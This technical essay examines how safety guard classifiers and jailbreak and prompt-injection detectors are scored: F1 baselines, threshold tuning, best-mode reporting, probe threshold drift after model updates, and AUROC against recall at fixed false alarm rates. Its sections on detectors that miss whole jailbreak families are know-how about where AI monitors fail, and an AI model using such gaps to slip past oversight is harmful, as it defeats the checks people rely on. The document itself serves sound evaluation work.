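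Balanced accuracy is macro recall over the safe and unsafe classes, so it doesn't change with prevalence. Ferrer points out that it assumes an error matters more the rarer its class is. If 10% of the test items are unsafe, one miss counts as much as nine false alarms, and the ratio reverses if 90% are unsafe. In the comparison of 14 guard models, where slightly more than half the items are unsafe, a false alarm counts 1.2 times as much as a miss (43,393 / 35,938), a ratio few people would deliberately choose for a safety metric.

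The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between a classifier's labels and the true ones. It is 1 for perfect labels and 0 on average for any kind of random guessing, and swapping "safe" and "unsafe" leaves it unchanged. But it depends on prevalence, as Opitz shows. In the example, Y has the higher MCC at 10% and 50% prevalence, and X has the higher MCC at 90%.

Some researchers want to replace F1 with MCC. *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance* (2020) collected experiments on software bugs that had reported both metrics, and found that the choice between them changed the result of 23% of pairwise comparisons between classifiers. For the 14 guard models, a count from the table in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* shows that it changes the result for 14 of the 91 pairs, or 15%. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*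 (2024) recommends dropping both metrics and setting an explicit penalty for each error instead.

Nemotron Safety ranks first on F1, balanced accuracy and MCC. Qwen Guard ranks second on F1, fifth on MCC and seventh on balanced accuracy. (The paper labels its balanced accuracy column "ROC-AUC", which is the same number when a classifier gives only yes-or-no answers.) F1 can also rank a nearly uninformative classifier above a better one. PoliteGuard, the politeness classifier, flags 59% of unsafe items and 54% of safe ones, so its labels carry almost no information about safety, and its MCC is 0.05. Its F1 is 0.578, well above Llama Guard's 0.468, although Llama Guard has an MCC of 0.264.

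### A classifier that flags everything

A classifier that flags everything has r = 1 and f = 1. Its F1 is

2π / (π + π + 1 − π) = 2π / (1 + π)

A classifier that flags every item has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the prevalence of unsafe items. This is 0.18 at 10% prevalence, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the items can't do better. If it flags a share c of the items at random, it catches the same share of the unsafe ones on average, and its expected F1 is 2πc / (π + c), which rises with c up to c = 1 at any prevalence.

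When a test has many unsafe items, F1 scores should be reported beside the score for flagging everything, but evaluators often leave that baseline out. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) asked 11 language models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions were safe. It ranked the models by F1 and included a coin toss for comparison, which scores 51.3. GPT-4o came first with 74.5, and the next best model scored 61.0. But 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so flagging every record would score 69.0 (2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690), higher than ten of the 11 models.

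*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, ran R-Judge on newer models and got usable results from 21. Always answering "unsafe" scored an F1 of 0.690. Five of the models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Two of the models above the baseline are just as informative. For each model, the audit reports balanced accuracy and the share of safe records that the model classified as safe. Recall is twice the balanced accuracy minus that share, so o3-mini's recall is 2 × 0.76 − 0.97 = 0.55. The recall figures and Llama's F1 below are calculated this way from rounded values.

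| | o3-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 55% | about 100% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 96% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.702 | about 0.70 | 0.690 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Llama and o3-mini have nearly the same F1 score. Llama would be useless as a monitor for a working agent because it would stop nearly every harmless action. o3-mini would miss almost half the unsafe records, but its warnings would be informative.

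The correlation the audit found between general knowledge and safety scores also depended on the metric. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with F1 on R-Judge but only 0.16 with the share of safe records recognized as safe. Wang and colleagues advise publishing all four counts and not relying on F1 alone when correct "safe" labels matter.

In another test of agent records, reported in *BraveGuard* (2026), the same Llama model has an F1 of 70.6, ahead of the paper's own guard at 68.2, although its accuracy is only 55.2% and the guard's is 67.4%. Its false alarm rate can be calculated from the published F1, accuracy and recall. True positives make up 0.706 × 0.448 / (2 × 0.294) = 53.8% of all records, and dividing by its recall of 98.3% gives a prevalence of 54.7%. Misses account for about 1% of all records, so the other 43.9 points of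 its 44.8% error rate are false alarms. Since 45.3% of the records are safe, Llama flagged about 97% of them. Flagging every record would have given an F1 of 70.7, slightly above both models. *BraveGuard* rightly attributes Llama's higher F1 to flagging too much.

The comparison of 14 guard models happens to have the same prevalence, 54.7%, so its baseline is also 0.707. Six models beat it, from Nemotron Safety at 0.761 to DynaGuard at 0.715, and the other eight fall below. Moving the cutoff that decides which items count as unsafe changes this baseline a great deal:

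| Cutoff | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of all items | 90.6% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.951 | 0.885 | 0.707 | 0.485 | 0.392 |
| Best F1 of any model | 0.819 | 0.822 | 0.761 | 0.618 | 0.553 |
| Models below the baseline | 14 | 14 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

At cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.4, no model has a higher F1 than a program that always answers "unsafe". The models' F1 scores are highest at these two cutoffs, but they are also least informative about whether the models work. A model that scores below this baseline isn't necessarily worse in practice than flagging everything. ShieldGemma, for example, has an F1 of only 0.586 at the standard cutoff, but it lets 88% of safe items through.

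### The argument for ranking by recall

Spelled out, the argument that Harsh and colleagues give for ranking by recall runs roughly as follows:

1. A miss does more harm than a false alarm.
2. The classifier with the highest recall misses the fewest unsafe items.
3. The candidates' false alarms are too similar, or matter too little, to affect the choice.
4. So the classifier with the highest recall is the best one for safety.

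The first premise is plausible for many products. A user whose harmless question gets blocked can usually rephrase it, while nobody can take back instructions for making a poison. A person in crisis whose request for help gets blocked is one exception. The second premise is true by definition for the items in the test.

The argument fails at the third premise, which Harsh and colleagues don't state. False alarms aren't negligible just because misses are worse, and the candidates' false alarm rates range from 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard to 54% for PoliteGuard. Without the third premise, a classifier that flags everything would rank first.

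A vendor could realistically enter such a classifier. Llama 3.1 8B came very close to being one in two separate tests, and a vendor that wants to climb a recall ranking can always make its model flag more. The paper also argues, reasonably, that a recall of 25% is insufficient however high the precision is. That supports setting a minimum recall for every candidate, but not using recall alone to rank the candidates that meet it.

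A better approach is to rank by recall only among classifiers whose false alarm rate stays below a limit, which keeps the priority on misses but excludes a classifier that flags everything. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for finance, medicine and law, calls the miss rate the most critical metric for safety-critical uses, but also reports recall with false alarms held to 1% and 5%.

Here is the ranking of the 14 models under different limits. The false alarm rates are calculated from recall and precision, as before.

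| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Model with the highest recall | Recall | Its false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Qwen Guard | 0.840 | 46% |
| 40% | Nemotron Safety | 0.773 | 31% |
| 30% | Granite Guardian | 0.688 | 25% |
| 20% | ShieldGemma | 0.455 | 12% |
| 10% | gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.249 | 7% |

A different model ranks first under each of the five limits. gpt-oss-safeguard ranks 13th of 14 on recall alone but first under the strictest limit, because no other model meets that limit. These rates describe each model only as the researchers ran it, and a model with an adjustable threshold might do better under a strict limit if retuned.

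Qwen Guard shows how much such an adjustment can matter. In loose mode, which counts its "controversial" label as safe, its recall is 46.75% and its precision is 89.12%. It flags 22,763 items, of which 20,286 are unsafe. The other 2,477 are false alarms, which amount to 6.9% of all safe items. These results would put it first in the last two rows of the table, narrowly ahead of ShieldGemma and far ahead of gpt-oss-safeguard. Harsh and colleagues defend their choice of strict mode partly by its higher F1 (0.756, against 0.613 in loose mode). But loose mode scores slightly higher on balanced accuracy (0.699 against 0.689) and also higher on MCC (0.439 against 0.400).

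A limit also creates an arbitrary cutoff. A limit of exactly 25% would exclude Granite Guardian by about a tenth of a percentage point, and DynaGuard would win with a recall of 0.666. An evaluator should set the limit before seeing the results and base it on a constraint of the product, such as how many wrongly flagged messages its moderators can review in a day.

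## Where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn

Under the strictest limits on false alarms, the best result came from Qwen Guard in loose mode, a setting that the published ranking didn't use. Evaluators can make most classifiers stricter or looser, usually by moving a threshold, and this choice can change which of two classifiers ranks higher. Published comparisons follow at least five conventions for drawing the line between safe and unsafe, and some tables mix them.

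### Five conventions

Many guard models answer "safe" or "unsafe", and evaluators often just use that answer.

If a classifier outputs a score, the usual threshold is 0.5. The two conventions can amount to the same thing. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team describes guard models that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text breaks a given rule. The team turns the probabilities of these two words into a score:

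score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score is above 0.5 exactly when "Yes" is more likely than "No". The team asks the question once for each type of harm and uses the highest score. A fixed threshold can also differ from 0.5. For its own models, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on guard models from Alibaba, uses a threshold of 0.5 on prompts and 0.8 on responses.

Evaluators can also tune the threshold on separate labeled data and keep it fixed during the test. A careful buyer would do this before deploying a classifier, but it requires extra labeled items.

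Some evaluators skip the separate data and report the best score that any threshold reaches on the test set itself. Others go further and choose the setting anew for each benchmark. The invented test of 20 prompts shows what these choices can add:

| Convention | Everyday threshold | Role-play threshold | Group-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.667 + 0.909) / 2 = 0.788 |
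| Best single threshold on the test set | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.800 + 0.889) / 2 = 0.844 |
| Best threshold for each group | 0.7 | 0.5 | (0.800 + 0.909) / 2 = 0.855 |

The raw scores are the same in all three rows. A threshold tuned on other prompts could at best match the second row.

These thresholds are separate from the cutoff that turns graded ratings into an answer key, such as the 0.5 cutoff for Perspective scores in the comparison of 14 guard models.

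Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had to make a similar decision about the answer key for *SEA-SafeguardBench*, which has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. In one part of the benchmark, four annotators voted on each item, and items without a clear majority got a third label, "sensitive". Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example, seemed safe to some annotators and unsafe to others. Because existing guards have no such label, the researchers counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reasoned that a chatbot can still handle a sensitive prompt carefully, while a sensitive response may already contain something risky. Qwen Guard's "controversial" label looks similar, but it is part of the classifier's output, so reinterpreting it changes only Qwen Guard's results.

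### The better of two modes

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests its models on seven English prompt datasets in both strict and loose mode, which differ in how they count prompts labeled "controversial". The published average uses the better mode's score on each dataset. The table compares the largest Qwen3Guard model with PolyGuard, an earlier multilingual guard. The strict and loose averages are recomputed from the dataset scores.

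| F1 | Qwen 8B, strict | Qwen 8B, loose | Better of the two | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
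| Sum / 7 | 603.6 / 7 = 86.2 | 604.1 / 7 = 86.3 | 630.0 / 7 = 90.0 | 609.0 / 7 = 87.0 |

Qwen leads PolyGuard by three points when its mode is chosen separately for each dataset, but trails by a little under one point when either mode is used throughout. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a published average of 88.1, which is higher than those of PolyGuard and WildGuard (85.8). It falls behind both when limited to a single mode, averaging 84.7 in strict mode and 84.6 in loose mode.

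The result for chatbot responses depends much less on the choice of mode. On seven English response datasets, Qwen's 8B model leads in both modes, averaging 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, while the best rival, WildGuard, averages 79.9.

The same pattern appears in *YuFeng-XGuard*, which retested many of the same models and listed the two modes as separate entries. On its ten prompt datasets, Qwen 8B averages 77.7 in strict mode and 78.1 in loose mode, both below PolyGuard's 79.4. Taking the better mode on each dataset would raise Qwen's average to 81.9 (818.9 / 10) and put it ahead of PolyGuard. On responses, Qwen 8B beats every rival except the YuFeng models in both modes.

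### Why the Qwen Team picks a mode for each dataset

The Qwen Team argues that the datasets follow different safety policies. Some label borderline prompts as safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others label anything risky as unsafe so that it can be stopped before it reaches the chatbot. WildGuard, for example, fits the labels in Aegis well but flags too much in OpenAI's moderation dataset. A classifier with only two labels has to mislabel some prompts in one of these datasets, however capable it is.

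The scores support this explanation. Loose mode's gain over strict mode comes entirely from ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset, where it scores 13.9 and 12.5 points higher. On Aegis, it scores 15.4 points lower. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. The team also found that policies vary less for responses than for prompts, which fits the more robust result for responses. On six of the seven response datasets, the 8B model's two modes differ by at most 1.6 points.

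Buyers can also choose a mode. A company that wants to tolerate borderline questions could reasonably pick the loose one based on the description of the two modes.

The Qwen Team chose the modes by looking at the test scores, a choice not available for the rival models. PolyGuard might also score higher on ToxicChat if it were more permissive. The table therefore doesn't show whether Qwen is better at recognizing harm or just has an extra setting.

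An experiment in the same report suggests that the setting matters most. The team trained a 4B model with and without the "controversial" label. These are the average F1 scores on the seven prompt datasets, recomputed from the individual results:

| Version of the 4B model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two labels | 600.7 / 7 = 85.8 |
| Three labels, strict mode | 599.0 / 7 = 85.6 |
| Three labels, loose mode | 595.9 / 7 = 85.1 |
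| Three labels, better mode on each dataset | 626.0 / 7 = 89.4 |

The third label doesn't raise the average in either mode. All of the 3.6-point gain comes from being able to switch.

To create the "controversial" label, the Qwen Team split its training data into two halves. On each half, it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one flagged more texts than the other. It then ran both models on the other half and marked the texts they disagreed about as "controversial". The label therefore covers roughly the texts between a strict threshold and a loose one, so choosing a mode is much like choosing between two thresholds.

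Different policies also can't explain every switch between strict and loose mode. For a test of responses in 17 languages, the 8B model's average uses strict mode in Japanese and Korean and loose mode in English, Chinese and the other languages listed separately. The texts are translations of the same material, so the policy should be the same. Here the rule just picks the higher score, though this raises the average by only about a tenth of a point.

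A buyer can't get the score of 90.0 from a single setting, and the wrong setting can perform much worse. On the 14-model benchmark, switching to loose mode dropped Qwen Guard from first to tenth on recall. On the multilingual prompts of RTP-LX, *YuFeng-XGuard* reports an F1 of 84.8 for Qwen 8B in strict mode and 48.9 in loose mode. A buyer who chose loose mode for its ToxicChat score would have a poor filter for those prompts.

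### Fairer ways to score a model with two modes

The simplest remedy is to list each mode separately. Rao and colleagues did this in 2024 for Aegis-Guard, an Nvidia model with a defensive and a permissive version. Both versions average 80.0 on five prompt datasets, but taking the better one on each dataset would have given 82.0 (410.2 / 5).

Separate entries also make it easier to see how two settings differ in behavior. Rao and colleagues placed each version in front of a chatbot as a filter and sent 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all written to look like jailbreaks. Without a filter, 79.8% of the attacks succeeded and the chatbot refused none of the harmless prompts.

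| Filter | Average F1 on five datasets | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 80.0 | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 80.0 | 32.7% | 3.6% |

A customer would hardly regard these as the same product, although their average F1 is identical.

An evaluator who thinks that policies really do differ could instead read each dataset's labeling rules and choose a mode before running the test. Or they could set aside part of each dataset, tune every classifier on it, including the rivals, and report results on the rest. This tuning would require numeric scores from models that normally answer in words, but evaluators can usually get these from the word probabilities of open models. They could also compare all the classifiers at the same false alarm rate.

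In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, the Exstill paper from November, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) follow the Qwen Team in scoring F1 in "best mode" and cite Qwen3Guard as the precedent. Their own guards have the same three labels, so they can be scored two ways on each benchmark, while Llama Guard 4 has two labels and can be scored only one way. Llama Guard 4 would probably still rank below the larger Exstill guard without best mode, because it trails by 13 to 15 points in English and best mode added only 3.7 points for Qwen 8B.

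The claim that the larger guard comes within a point of Qwen's 4B model is less affected, because both are scored in whichever mode gives the higher F1. The paper doesn't specify which mode produced its false alarm rates. A buyer should check this before combining them with the F1 scores, since the best F1 may come from loose mode and the false alarm rate from strict mode.

### ShieldGemma's optimal F1

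The comparison in Google's *ShieldGemma* paper is an older and more direct example of choosing a threshold after the test. It reports "optimal F1" (the best F1 at any threshold) for models that output probabilities, such as ShieldGemma, and ordinary F1 for models that only give a label, such as WildGuard.

| F1 | ShieldGemma 9B (best threshold) | WildGuard (its own label) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.821 | 0.721 |
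| ToxicChat | 0.694 | 0.708 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.715 |

The difference between the averages is the 4.3-point lead over WildGuard reported in the paper's abstract. The comparison doesn't include ShieldGemma's F1 at a fixed threshold, so a reader can't tell how much of the lead comes from tuning the threshold.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists scores of 82.1 on OpenAI's dataset and 69.4 on ToxicChat for ShieldGemma 9B, and 80.5 and 72.9 for the 27B version. All four match Google's "optimal" figures to the digit, so the Qwen Team presumably copied them. The table labels them only "F1", the same heading it uses for the results WildGuard got from its plain labels. Mixing the two kinds of score doesn't affect the order much, because the two ShieldGemma models have the lowest averages in the table (70.4 and 70.0).

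*YuFeng-XGuard* has a new test of ShieldGemma that comes closest to a fixed-threshold result, although it doesn't state the threshold. The 9B model scores 79.6 on OpenAI's dataset and 72.0 on ToxicChat. Its ToxicChat score is higher than Google's supposed optimum of 69.4, which would be impossible with the same texts and raw scores. One or the other must have differed, perhaps because the test used different policy wording or a different portion of ToxicChat.

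In that test WildGuard gets 72.3 and 64.1, so ShieldGemma leads by more than seven points on both datasets. Tuning alone probably doesn't explain that lead. Across all ten datasets, though, WildGuard averages 76.6 and ShieldGemma 67.9.

### Why tuning on the test set flatters

When a threshold is chosen because it scores best on one set of texts, its score is partly luck. Suppose ten thresholds all have a true F1 of 80, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the ten measured scores will be about 83 on average. Real thresholds share most of their items, so their errors are correlated and the average overestimate is smaller, though never negative.

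Lipton and colleagues call this a "winner's curse" and show that F1 is particularly prone to it. They consider a classifier whose scores carry no information about the texts, for which the best policy under F1 is to flag everything. If 1% of the items are unsafe, there is a 1% chance that the item with the highest score is unsafe. When it is, and the test set has fewer than about 10,000 items, flagging only that item gives a higher F1 than flagging all of them. An evaluator who tunes on this test set would then choose an extremely high threshold, although the best threshold for new data is the lowest one.

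A larger test set reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a separate threshold for each dataset. In a product, new messages arrive without labels, so nobody can pick the threshold that will turn out best for them. A score from the best threshold therefore shows how well a classifier could do if someone tuned it perfectly. This is useful if every classifier in the comparison is scored the same way.

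### The best threshold for F1 is at most 0.5

Using a threshold of 0.5 for every classifier avoids tuning on the test set, but it isn't neutral. Lipton and colleagues proved that the best threshold for F1 is half of the best attainable F1 when a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 are unsafe.

The reason follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (u + f), with u unsafe items and f flagged ones.

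1. Take an item that the classifier doesn't flag yet, with a calibrated score of s.
2. Flagging it raises the numerator by 2s on average, because the item is unsafe with probability s.
3. It raises the denominator by 1, because f grows by one and u stays the same.
4. A fraction rises when the ratio of what is added on top to what is added below exceeds its current value. F1 therefore rises if 2s / 1 > F1, or s > F1 / 2.
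5. Flagging more items keeps raising F1 until the next item's score is down to half the F1 reached so far.

For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the best attainable F1, so it is 0.4 when the best F1 is 0.8 and 0.25 when the best F1 is 0.5. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold can't exceed 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect classifier. A threshold of 0.5 is too high for every other classifier, by the largest margin for those with the lowest attainable F1.

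Under this rule, whether a classifier should flag a text depends on the other texts in the test. An item with a 10% chance of being unsafe is worth flagging if it is the most suspicious one in the set. In a large set where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is 1/3 and the same item shouldn't be flagged. This is hard to defend as a policy for moderating messages, since the harm in a message doesn't depend on what other people sent.

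Tuning thresholds to maximize macro F1, the average of F1 over categories, can give absurd results. Lipton and colleagues did this for a system that tagged biomedical papers with 26,853 subject terms. For "Humans", the best F1 was 0.916 and the threshold was 0.458. For "Platypus", the system had almost no useful information, so the best F1 was 0.0005 and the threshold was 0.0002. It tagged more than a third of the test papers with "Platypus". A safety classifier tuned this way could flag a large share of harmless messages for a rare harm that it can't recognize and still have a respectable macro F1.

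### F1 peaks near 0.1 for two guard models

Tasawong and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on their Southeast Asian benchmark. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest near 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. They conclude that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may considerably understate how well these models perform.

Lipton's rule explains only part of this. If the scores were calibrated, a best threshold of 0.1 would mean a best F1 of only 0.2, but both models separate safe from harmful texts far better than that. Their scores must therefore be badly calibrated on this benchmark, with many harmful texts scoring well below 0.5. The researchers' results for "sensitive" items also suggest poor calibration. They expected these items to get middling scores, but the models they examined usually scored them as clearly safe or clearly harmful.

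The threshold made little difference to Gemma 3 27B, a general chat model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier. It caught a lot of unsafe content but also flagged too much safe content at almost any threshold. In a comparison with ShieldGemma at 0.5, the choice of threshold could therefore lower ShieldGemma's results much more than Gemma 3 27B's.

This doesn't make 0.1 a good default. Tasawong and colleagues found the peak on the test data, and a lower threshold also produces more false alarms. A company would have to find a threshold using its own messages, and it might not want to maximize F1. For their main ranking, the researchers avoid the problem by using a metric that covers all thresholds.

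### A good threshold can go bad

Even a threshold tuned on separate data may stop working when a model changes. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* for probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input instead of the text. Probes take little extra compute because the language model has already done most of the computing. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to screen traffic.

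Shire and Kim trained each probe on one version of an open model and set the probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probe or its threshold. They ran 18 such tests on 16 public model updates, in two groups of nine.

In the first group, most updates turned a raw language model into a chat model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the second group, nearly all the updates started from models that already had some chat training. The rate at least doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not be why the first group did worse.

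A fall in false alarms can be more dangerous than a rise, because the probe may also be missing more unsafe messages. When Mistral's 7B chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's false alarm rate dropped to about a twentieth of its earlier level, but its recall fell from 74% to 37%. A company that tracked only complaints about blocked messages would probably have mistaken this for an improvement.

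AUC, a common check, would not have shown any of this, since it never changed by more than 0.006 in these 18 tests. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. In the 20-prompt example, adding 0.12 to every score would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.38. The classifier would also flag the safe prompts at 0.44 and 0.40, which would raise its false alarm rate from 2 in 12 to 4 in 12 without changing recall or AUC.

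The repair requires no new labels. Shire and Kim kept 1,000 harmless prompts from before the update, scored them again with the new model, and reset the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine tests of the first group.

Guards that read only text, such as WildGuard or Llama Guard, don't depend on the chatbot's internal activity, so updating the chatbot wouldn't change their scores on the same text. But retraining the guard itself could shift its scores. If the vendor keeps the old threshold, the guard could then block a different share of harmless messages, even if its AUC stays the same.

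## Scores that cover many thresholds, and recall at a fixed false alarm rate

AUC summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds, so evaluators can use it without choosing one. But a product runs at a single threshold, usually one with few false alarms, and the classifier with the highest AUC may not perform best at that threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, AUC hardly changed even when a probe's false alarm rate rose fifteenfold.

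### Three scores from one ranked list

Sorting the 20 invented prompts by raw score, highest first, gives this order, with U for unsafe and S for safe:

U U U U U U S S U S S U S S S S S S S S

Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe prompts and raises more false alarms:

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 / 12 = 0% | 6 / 8 = 75% | 6 / 6 = 100% |
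| 0.50 | 2 / 12 = 16.7% | 7 / 8 = 87.5% | 7 / 9 = 77.8% |
| 0.33 | 4 / 12 = 33.3% | 8 / 8 = 100% | 8 / 12 = 66.7% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it, called AUROC or just AUC, equals the chance that a random unsafe item scores above a random safe one. The example has 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of one unsafe and one safe prompt, and the unsafe prompt scores higher in 90 of them, so AUROC is 90 / 96 = 0.938. Random scores would give about 0.5.

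A common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to go down the list, note the precision at each unsafe item, and average, which here gives (6 × 1 + 7/9 + 8/12) / 8 = 0.931. Random scores would give roughly the prevalence, here 0.40, so areas from different test sets are hard to compare. For example, OpenAI reports 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.950 for sexual content, but readers can't tell which category its classifier handles better without knowing how common each is in the test set.

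The third score is recall at a fixed false alarm rate. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the false alarm rate reaches a limit, then measures recall. In the example, a 20% limit allows two false alarms and gives a recall of 87.5%. A 1% limit allows none and gives a recall of 75%.

### Two curves that cross

If one classifier's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it has both the larger area and the higher recall at any limit. If the curves cross, the two scores can disagree. In this invented example, straight lines connect the points:

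| False alarm rate | Recall of J | Recall of K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 20% | 60% |
| 10% | 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each area is the sum of three strips, with the width of each strip multiplied by the average recall in it:

- J: 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.906
- K: 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.827

J has the larger area under its curve by eight points, but at a 1% false alarm rate it catches only a third as many unsafe items as the other classifier. The curves cross at a false alarm rate of 7%. About 94% of J's area comes from false alarm rates above 10%, which few products could tolerate, while the part of the curve below 1% can add at most 0.01 to the area.

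Classifiers' curves often cross in practice. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) points out that evaluators usually compare similar classifiers, whose curves lie close together. He cites a 1998 study in which only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every threshold.

### Jailbreak detectors with high AUROC and low recall

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the gap between the two scores for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a chat model's internal activity, on four open chat models and twelve families of known jailbreak prompts. For comparison, they added a simple perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable. They set thresholds on about 1,000 harmless ToxicChat prompts and checked false alarms on 500 others.

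The highest mean AUROC was 0.962. At the 1% limit, no internal detector had a mean recall above 0.416, and that figure belonged to a different detector. These are four of the results, averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector and chat model | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama 3 | 0.962 | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| Linear probe, Llama 3 | 0.938 | 0.416 | 0.683 |
| MTK, Llama 2 | 0.935 | 0.125 | 0.570 |
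| Perplexity filter, Llama 2 | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.252 |

MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama 3, it beats the linear probe on AUROC and on recall at a 5% false alarm rate, but at a 1% rate the probe's recall is more than twice MTK's. On Llama 2, even the perplexity filter has higher recall than MTK at the 1% rate, although the filter's AUROC is little better than chance. The filter catches every prompt in one of the 12 families, which adds 1/12 = 0.083 to its mean recall.

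Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their table is not a ranking of detectors, because they had to adapt two of the four. MTK's AUROC may also overstate its performance, because it depends on a random seed, and the seed in MTK's published configuration for Llama 3 gave a higher AUROC than any other seed they tried. The averages also give equal weight to families of very different sizes, from 19 prompts to 500.

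Results for single families are more extreme. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and chat model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a recall below 0.20 at the 5% limit. For one family on Llama 3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but caught only one prompt in 500.

This can happen when a family's scores bunch together. Suppose every prompt in a family gets the same score, higher than the scores of 91.8% of safe prompts. AUROC is then 0.918, but the detector catches none of the family until the false alarm rate reaches 8.2%, when it catches all of it. MTK came close to this on Llama 2, where its recall on the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

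### Prompt-injection detectors, where the order mostly holds

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, report all three kinds of score. They trained detectors of prompt injections and jailbreaks on three different splits of a small dataset and averaged the results. One of their test sets pairs 339 attacks with 339 harmless prompts that contain suspicious-looking words. On it, a simple model based on word frequencies competes with DeBERTa, a small language model that they trained as a classifier:

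| | AUROC | Precision-recall area | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.923 | 0.908 | 0.232 | 0.545 | 0.752 |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.352 | 0.600 | 0.643 |

The word-frequency model has the higher score on both areas, while DeBERTa has higher recall at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%. But the results varied so much between splits that this reversal could be due to chance. At 1%, the standard deviations are 0.091 and 0.192, so the gap of 0.120 in recall has a standard error of about √((0.091² + 0.192²) / 3) = 0.12.

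On the paper's three other test sets, AUROC and recall at a 1% false alarm rate rank the four basic models (word frequencies, a text-embedding model, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) in the same order. AUROC is therefore often a reasonable guide to which detector is better, but it doesn't reliably show how much a detector will catch. For example, RoBERTa's AUROC is 0.868 on one test set and 0.840 on another, but its recall drops from 44% to 10%.

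### Whether the precision-recall area suits rare classes better

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area when unsafe items are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They show that the two areas have closely related formulas:

AUROC = 1 − average of f

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / q)

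Here π is the prevalence, and the averages are over the unsafe items. For each unsafe item, f is the false alarm rate and q is the share of all items flagged when the threshold is just low enough to flag that item. In the 20-prompt example, f is zero for the first six unsafe prompts, 2/12 for the seventh and 4/12 for the eighth. These sum to 0.5, so AUROC is 1 − 0.5 / 8 = 0.938, as before.

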